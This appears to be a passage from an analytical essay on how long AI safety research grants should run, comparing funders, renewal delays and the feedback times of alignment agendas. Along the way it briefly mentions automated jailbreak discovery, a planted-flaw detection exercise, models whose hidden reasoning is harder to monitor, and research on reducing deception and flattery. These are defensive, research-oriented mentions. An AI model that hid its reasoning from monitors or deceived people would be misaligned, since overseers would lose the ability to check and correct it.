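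It is also unclear whether short grants leave the field with bolder or more timid researchers. Myers and Tham found that professors who disliked risk cared more about a grant's length, so short grants may put off cautious people. But someone with savings and no children can live on six-month grants and still choose very safe research.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, mostly agreed with Carey but worried that longer grants would encourage people to stay with work they ought to leave. If researchers have to apply every year anyway, proposing a new project takes little more effort than proposing the old one. Scher thought this mattered most for junior people, who are still looking for the right work, and added that being on a grant had made him less likely to switch. Carey agreed that one-year funding seemed fine for people early in their careers, but found it hard to justify for people and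 organisations with significant track records.

The two therefore nearly agreed, though neither had data on how often grantees change projects. A funder could reduce the problem Scher described by letting grantees change projects without asking. One software engineer with an LTFF grant changed plans partway through and credited that freedom with winning a place at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

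### Monthly grants that continue by default

Chen proposed instead a grant that would renew automatically every month. The funder and researcher would roughly agree on what the work should produce, the researcher would send updates, and the money would continue unless the funder stopped it. Chen hoped that frequent, low-stress contact would replace the full application round.

A monthly grant can be as secure as a yearly one. A commenter called Larks compared an employee whose company can dismiss them at two weeks' notice with someone who has a one-year contract and must then reapply. The contract legally guarantees 50 more weeks of work than the job does, yet many people prefer the job because they expect it to continue. If a funder stops 2 per cent of its monthly grants each month, the average grant lasts 50 months. One-year grants would need a renewal rate of 76 per cent to last as long.

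The arrangement could also give researchers a reason to explore, as long as they trusted the funder to renew after a failure. But monthly updates could discourage exploration if researchers thought a few dull ones might end their funding. The funder could help by saying in advance which results, if any, would lead it to stop funding the work.

Elizabeth, a grantee who liked the idea, pointed out that it depends on good grantmakers, who were already in short supply. If 100 grantees each needed half an hour of a grantmaker's time every month, that would take 600 hours a year. Evaluating one application a year from each grantee would take more time only if each application took over six hours.

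Other commenters suggested ways to make the end of a grant less abrupt. Montgomery proposed longer grants that either side could end with notice. Another proposed that a funder giving $1 million for one year should automatically give $200,000 the next. On the LTFF's median one-year grant, 20% would be $16,000, or about two and a half months' pay. That is far less than HHMI's two-year phase-down, but it would cover a typical wait for a decision from another fund.

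### How much work a funder sees before renewal

A researcher on a one-year grant has less than a year of work to show when applying for the next one. One commenter in the debate estimated that the researcher needs results after about six months, because decisions are slow, deadlines fall at awkward times and payment can take longer still. The table gives the months of work a researcher can show when applying early enough for the new money to arrive as the old money runs out.

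| Length of current grant | New money takes 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 months | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 24 months | 23 | 21 | 18 |

On paper, the LTFF was near the first column. It replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021), and its median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. But a researcher who can't afford a gap in funding has to plan for a decision slower than the median. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one applicant describes emailing the fund twice in four months without an answer, and the fund apologises for the delay.

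Payment can also be slow after a quick decision. Elizabeth had an answer within a week from Lightspeed Grants, a fund set up to be fast, but was still waiting for payment two months later. Oliver Habryka, who ran it and also helped manage the LTFF, said that the main bottleneck in its larger round was getting donors to decide how much to give. Another commenter, porby, applied for a new grant too late, was refused and had to stop safety research for a while. Porby wrote that a gap would have been manageable with six months' warning.

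Faster decisions could help people on short grants about as much as longer terms. If the wait for a renewal decision falls from six months to one, a researcher on a one-year grant has eleven months of work to show when applying, instead of six. Lengthening the grant to 18 months without speeding up the decision would give them twelve, but would cost the funder another six months of pay.

The field's newer funds are trying to be faster, but neither has much of a record yet. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time and has hired a full-time head, but has not committed to a response time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started, through which the LTFF's managers planned to distribute much of their remaining money. Lightcone Commons expects to hold a round roughly every three months, so someone who just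 misses one could wait about three months for the next to begin.

### Whether short grants favour work that is easy to explain

Reviewers who have little finished work to judge must rely heavily on what an applicant can explain. In the debate that Carey started, a commenter called rime argued that this could exclude a lot of valuable research. Suppose a funder wants projects in the top tenth for impact and the top tenth for ease of explanation. If the two are unrelated, the funder misses nine in ten of the highest-impact projects. It would miss fewer if high-impact projects were generally easier to explain, but rime suspected that they are sometimes harder to explain, because companies already take up many of the valuable ideas that are easy to explain. Rime proposed several years of basic income for motivated people.

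John Wentworth's experience suggests that the pressure of short grants is bearable, at least for some. Wentworth is an independent researcher who studies the theory of agency, or what it means for a system to pursue goals. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021), he reports spending about a day on each grant application, while proposals to the big American agencies take weeks to write. He got decisions in about a month.

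That one day, though, comes after a great deal of other writing. According to Wentworth, Habryka thought a successful applicant for alignment research usually needed one of three things: an application that showed a real grasp of the problem, which was rare; a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted; or visible online work that showed the same grasp. Wentworth expects most newcomers to need the online work, and advises them to publish their strategy, the intuitions behind it and many examples. He calls the application "a drop in the bucket" compared with that work.

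Wentworth thinks this writing is worthwhile because alignment has no shared framework, which makes explaining one's ideas to people who think differently a central part of the research. Myers similarly argues that writing proposals is partly scholarship, but the point seems more convincing here because the explanations are public and other researchers can use them. Still, someone who needs two years before they can explain their ideas would struggle to get a first grant this way.

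Short grants did not force Wentworth out of theory. He won his first in late 2019. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists another of $35,000, and EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) describes a $50,000 grant that the LTFF recommended to a private donor. In September 2022 the fund gave him $180,000 for a year. His case may not be typical, because he knew some of the people who made the decisions, and people who failed to get funding for theoretical work are less likely to write guides to getting it.

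The LTFF's own explanations show that it didn't always need to understand or agree with research to fund it. Habryka had long been unexcited by Turner's research directions, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. He was impressed that the research kept producing more of interest than he had expected. He also recommended $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years of mathematical work on alignment. Bergal and colleagues record that he had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central work and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on her contributions to other discussions.

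In these cases a researcher's reputation made up for work that was hard to judge. Newcomers with difficult ideas lack this advantage, because they have neither results nor anyone to vouch for them. The researcher in southern Japan gave this as one reason he had failed to win funding. Carey is probably right that experienced people need multi-year grants more for their careers, but newcomers may need them more if their research is hard to explain.

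Funders can also favour familiar work regardless of how long their grants last. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Longer grants would not help applicants who didn't meet that bar.

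Short grants might still add to the problem by increasing the number of applications. The LTFF received about 35 a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. Much of the increase must have come from growing interest in AI safety, but the fund's typical stipend lasts six months, which also leads to many repeat applications. Elizabeth noted that evaluators who spend less time on each application lean towards work that is legible and familiar.

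Better-informed evaluators might reduce the bias towards familiar work, but they may also be slower. The LTFF relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. According to the announcement of its closure, this was a good choice because full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply enough to back promising ideas that others overlook. The Transformative AI Fund's full-time staff may answer applicants sooner, but if the announcement is right, they may also be more inclined to choose work that is easy to explain.

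This evidence makes it likely that independent researchers feel some pressure to do visible work, especially before their first grant, but it doesn't show that grant length causes that pressure. NIH has renewed risky grants less often than safe ones, but nobody seems to have checked whether AI safety funds do the same.

### What came of the short grants

Opinions differ on how much the short grants achieved. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) cites a six-month, $40,000 stipend that led to work much like research Anthropic later published to great interest. It adds that Anthropic is believed to have hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders. A former MATS participant had the impression that relatively little came of the grants many fellow participants had received to continue their research after the programme.

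Both accounts could be right, since the LTFF expected a few successes to justify many disappointments. But a funder tends to mention its best grants, and a participant sees only some of the other grants. Neither account shows what the same people would have done with two years of funding.

The LTFF's records could provide a rough test. Its managers gave applications numerical ratings, so a researcher with access to them could compare people with similar ratings who received six-month and twelve-month grants. The researcher would have to allow for the length each person requested, and follow them for several years to see who was still doing research, who had changed direction and whose project had failed. The comparison would provide little evidence about grants of three years or more, because the fund made almost none.

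## Matching grant length to how soon research shows results

A year is long enough to judge some AI safety projects and far too short for others, so a single standard length will suit few of them. A funder could instead make the time between reviews longer than each project's feedback time, which is how long the research takes to produce informative evidence of whether it is working. If the funder reviewed a project sooner, it would have to rely on impressions, and if it waited much longer, it would risk paying for work it could have known was failing. Ricón argues on Nintil that choosing a grant length means choosing how far apart to put milestones, which leads to much the same rule.

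Research projects usually show results before they are finished. One NSF grantee whom Ricón quotes wanted four-year grants because a student couldn't complete a project in three years, but a good reviewer might have been able to judge that project after one year.

### Estimating feedback time

Before the grant starts, the researcher can name the first result that would change a competent reviewer's mind about continuing the project, and estimate when that result will arrive and how reliable it will be. It must be a result that could show the project is failing. "A published paper" is a poor choice because researchers can usually publish something from a project that isn't working.

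Whether a result is reliable enough depends on the decision it has to inform. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 30 per cent chance of being sound and would renew at anything above 25 per cent. If sound agendas produce a good result with probability *a* and unsound ones with probability *b*, the chance that the agenda is sound after a good result is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2, a good result raises the chance to 63 per cent and a bad one lowers it to 10 per cent, so the funder can use the result to decide whether to renew. With *a* at 0.55 and *b* at 0.45, the figures are 34 and 26 per cent. The funder would renew either way, so this result doesn't count as feedback and the wait for feedback continues to the next result.

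How long a project will take to produce a result is uncertain. If half of sound projects get their result within 12 months and nine in ten within 20, a review at 12 months will find that half have no result yet. Giving nine in ten enough time, plus three months for a decision, requires a grant of 23 months.

Researchers have a reason to name a late date for results, since it postpones the review. A funder can ask someone outside the project for a second estimate, and over the years it can check which kinds of estimates were accurate.

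### Three alignment agendas

Experiments on current AI models can give an answer within months. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The method should do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the test (a report comparing the two sets of findings), a target date of 1 January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" of success.

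Anthropic compared its automated system with outside searches that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and on 6 October completed the goal it had set seven and a half months earlier. The company was judging its own work, but the timeline is still useful for comparing grant lengths. A researcher on a one-year grant could have finished before reapplying, while one on a six-month grant with a three-month wait for a decision would have had to reapply in mid-May, less than a month into the comparison.

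Anthropic's research on interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside AI models, took longer to reach each milestone. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates its work on language models to 2021. The team quickly found some simple mechanisms, but most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated concepts. This blocked progress until about 2023, when sparse autoencoders began to separate the concepts. By 2024 the team had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and by 2025 it could trace some of the steps in a model's reasoning. It also ran an exercise in which one group planted a flaw in a model and other groups looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

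How long feedback took here depends on the question. It took about two years to learn that the method could find readable concepts, and about four years to get evidence that the tools could help find a flaw. A funder interested mainly in safety would have had to wait for the later result.

The early evidence may also have been misleading. The most famous jumbled neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the apparent jumble in that model on faults in its design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. If he is right, the standard reading was wrong, though a reviewer would have had good reason to accept it.

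Mathematical theory took even longer to show results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published its first report in 2021, on how to elicit a model's knowledge. Winer (2026) reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the agenda has developed quickly since about March 2025, largely because of an idea called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle is that one should be able to estimate a program's behavior from its structure about as accurately as by running it on many random inputs. This has given ARC many concrete technical problems to work on. ARC hopes to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train it to make that less likely.

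Outsiders could assess the research before this. In May 2025 ARC recommended three essays by David Matolcsi, a former employee, on obstacles to its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists their subjects as finding explanations of a model's behaviour, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. But Winer writes that the earlier accounts of ARC's work omit much of what it now considers central. A panel that relied on those accounts in mid-2025 could have stopped the research just as it was becoming easier to judge.

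| Agenda | Start | First informative result | Time taken | Shortest grant that fits, with a three-month decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | February 2026 | comparison with outside searchers | 7.5 months | about 11 months |
| Anthropic's interpretability research | 2021 | readable concepts | about 2 years | about 2¼ years |
| The same, judged by its use for safety | 2021 | finding a planted flaw | about 4 years | about 4¼ years |
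| ARC's theory | 2021 | a principle that yields concrete problems | a little over 3 years | about 3½ years |

These agendas all lasted long enough to produce a reported result, so they probably make feedback look quicker and more certain than it usually is. None of them depended on one person's short grant. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which expected single projects to last six months to two years, was especially keen to fund ways of estimating rare misbehaviour, a problem close to ARC's. Grants of that length could have suited ARC's newer problems, but not the years spent finding them.

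### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aims

Besides the need to explain misbehaviour, Anthropic's interpretability team had other reasons to turn towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey also points to the difficulty of monitoring newer models. People have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

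Researchers changed direction because of progress as well as need. They had struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but were making progress in translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, and chose to measure their progress by empirical feedback.

The new work has a short feedback time because there are real incidents to explain. The longer agenda wasn't necessarily a mistake, and Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think. But a grant planned around the feedback time of the 2021 agenda would have been a poor fit by 2026 if it had tied the team to its original project. Researchers need more freedom to change direction during a grant when their work has a longer feedback time.

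### When no result is coming

A longer grant helps when informative results are slow to arrive. If such results are unlikely within any practical grant length, reviewers will probably still have to judge the work without them, only later.

Steven Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mostly from a learning algorithm that is different from, and more powerful than, today's language models, and studies how to make AI of that kind safe. The main worry in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) is the same as it was in 2019. The most direct test of this work would be for someone to build such an AI, and no grant to a safety researcher, whether for one year or ten, would make that happen sooner. Meanwhile, a funder can use Byrnes's yearly reviews to check whether the arguments are getting better. A funder can still back a researcher like this on judgement, in which case the grant's length should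 depend on what the researcher needs to keep working.

Some research can't show results until AI improves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI development in 2023 would have done little for alignment, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine. Some questions that nobody could test in 2023 may now take months to test, so funders should re-estimate the time to results at each renewal.

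A funder can also miss feedback because each panel sees only one piece of the plan, as in Ricón's example of the cheaper methylation array. Keeping the same reviewers and showing them the whole plan would solve this without lengthening the grant.

### Short and long AI timelines

A project's results may come too late if AI transforms the research first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast relies heavily on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. A funder that doubts the forecast might plan for AI to take decades longer.

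The next table shows what the difference between the forecasts could mean for a grant, assuming that research is useful only if it arrives before AI takes over the field. On the short forecast, the yearly chance of this happening is 60 per cent, which roughly matches a date in 2027. On the long forecast, it is an assumed 3 per cent, which gives an even chance of it happening within about 23 years.

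| Result arrives after | Chance it is in time, short timelines | Long timelines | Even odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 97% | 69% |
| 3 years | 6% | 91% | 49% |
| 5 years | 1% | 86% | 43% |

A funder that is sure of short timelines should avoid five-year projects. But one that gives short and long timelines even odds loses little by waiting for results until year five instead of year three, because if AI hasn't taken over by year three, the long forecast is probably right. Late results could also still be useful, since a theory that people have made precise could be a good starting point for AI researchers.

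Anthropic faced a version of this choice over a plan involving isolated computer networks. It came to doubt that the networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive, but still planned to complete the first phase so that it could make a better-informed decision (Anthropic, 2026). Keeping the informative first stage of a long project is a sensible compromise when that stage costs little.

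Short timelines also make repeated applications more expensive, because they use up time that the researcher can't replace. Take someone with 18 useful months left. Three six-month grants require two renewals. If each takes two weeks of writing and has a one-in-five chance of a three-month gap in funding, the expected loss is

2 × (2 + 0.2 × 13) = 9.2 weeks

or 12 per cent of the time. Early reviews can save time too, by freeing people from hopeless projects. A review at six months that moved someone to better work would save that person a year, so the reviews would be worthwhile if they did this for more than about 18 per cent of researchers. They are unlikely to manage it in projects whose first informative result takes a year. Short timelines are therefore a better argument for choosing projects with early results than for interrupting them before those results arrive.

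Funders should also expect the forecasts to change during a grant. In the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he thought there was a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

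A slowdown could move the dates the other way. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. The pause may not slow development inside the company. But Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and researchers could use those years better if funders hadn't already stopped every project that looked too slow.

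### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI assistance has shortened feedback time for some experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and checked its scores on safety tests. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the humans' ideas didn't improve the results.

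These problems suit automation because a test score shows whether a fix has worked. Chen and colleagues contrast them with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where human judges can miss an AI's mistakes.

Theory contains both kinds of work. AI can now prove difficult theorems, and computers can check the proofs, so a theorist with a precise conjecture may get an answer quickly. It is harder to check whether the conjecture captures the right thing about real AI systems. If *c* is the time spent on checkable work, *j* the time spent on judgement, and AI makes the checkable part *k* times faster, feedback time becomes

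*c*/*k* + *j*

Suppose an experiment takes five months of checkable work and one month of judgement, while a theory takes six months of proofs and 18 months of finding the right question. If AI makes the checkable work ten times faster, the experiment's feedback time falls from six months to one and a half, but the theory's falls only from 24 months to about 19. AI might also help people find better questions, which would shorten the theory's feedback time further. Nobody seems to have measured this, but ARC's history suggests that the long wait comes before the problems are precise. For now, a funder has more reason to shorten the review interval for experiments than for early-stage theory.

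### Grants for an uncertain horizon

Several designs let a funder respond to new information without leaving researchers suddenly unpaid. The table compares their costs for 50 researchers at $80,000 a year, the Long-Term Future Fund's median one-year grant.

| Design | Pay after a decision to stop | Most money the funder must set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year grant with light check-ins | whatever remains of the three years | $12 million |
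| 18-month grant, extended by six months twice a year | 12 months | $6 million |
| Open-ended grant with six months' notice | 6 months | $2 million |
| One month's notice, then half pay for six months | equal to 4 months | $1.3 million |

Three-year grants with light check-ins suit research with slow but real feedback. The check-ins can help the work if the people doing them can't cut off the funding. In 2021 Adam Gleave, a manager at EA Funds, set a high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported $60,000 for a year of Adam Shimi's research, partly because Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Hubinger was also helping manage the fund but took no part in the vote on Shimi's grant.

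Rolling extensions and notice periods can offer the same security, but a late decision uses up the researcher's remaining months under a rolling extension, while pay continues under a notice period until the funder acts. Notice periods are therefore safer for researchers whose funders often take months to reply.

Neither design protects a slow project unless the funder also promises not to give notice before the first informative result is due. A theorist with a feedback time of three years would need three protected years, followed by a notice period. In case AI advances quickly, the funder could add a clause letting it reconsider the plan if AI reaches an agreed milestone. This would make the funding less certain, but it wouldn't penalise a failed experiment.

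Under any of these designs, it would help to state the terms early. In *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, a 2023 discussion that Carey began, one grantee thought that few people funded by Open Philanthropy knew what would earn them more funding or when they would hear. A funder could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in the award letter which result would inform its decision and when that result is likely.

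The funder also has to be able to keep its promise in a bad year. Another commenter recalled that a grant programme for community organisers had briefly offered two-year renewals, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain. A funder with $2 million in reserve can honestly offer those 50 researchers six months' notice, but not three years.

Tapering pay is the cheapest of these options, but it helps least with research whose results come late. It gives people time to write up their findings, hand over unfinished work and look for another job. One commenter suggested bridge loans for researchers who are only waiting for a payment or a decision. These would cost the funder even less because researchers would usually repay them.
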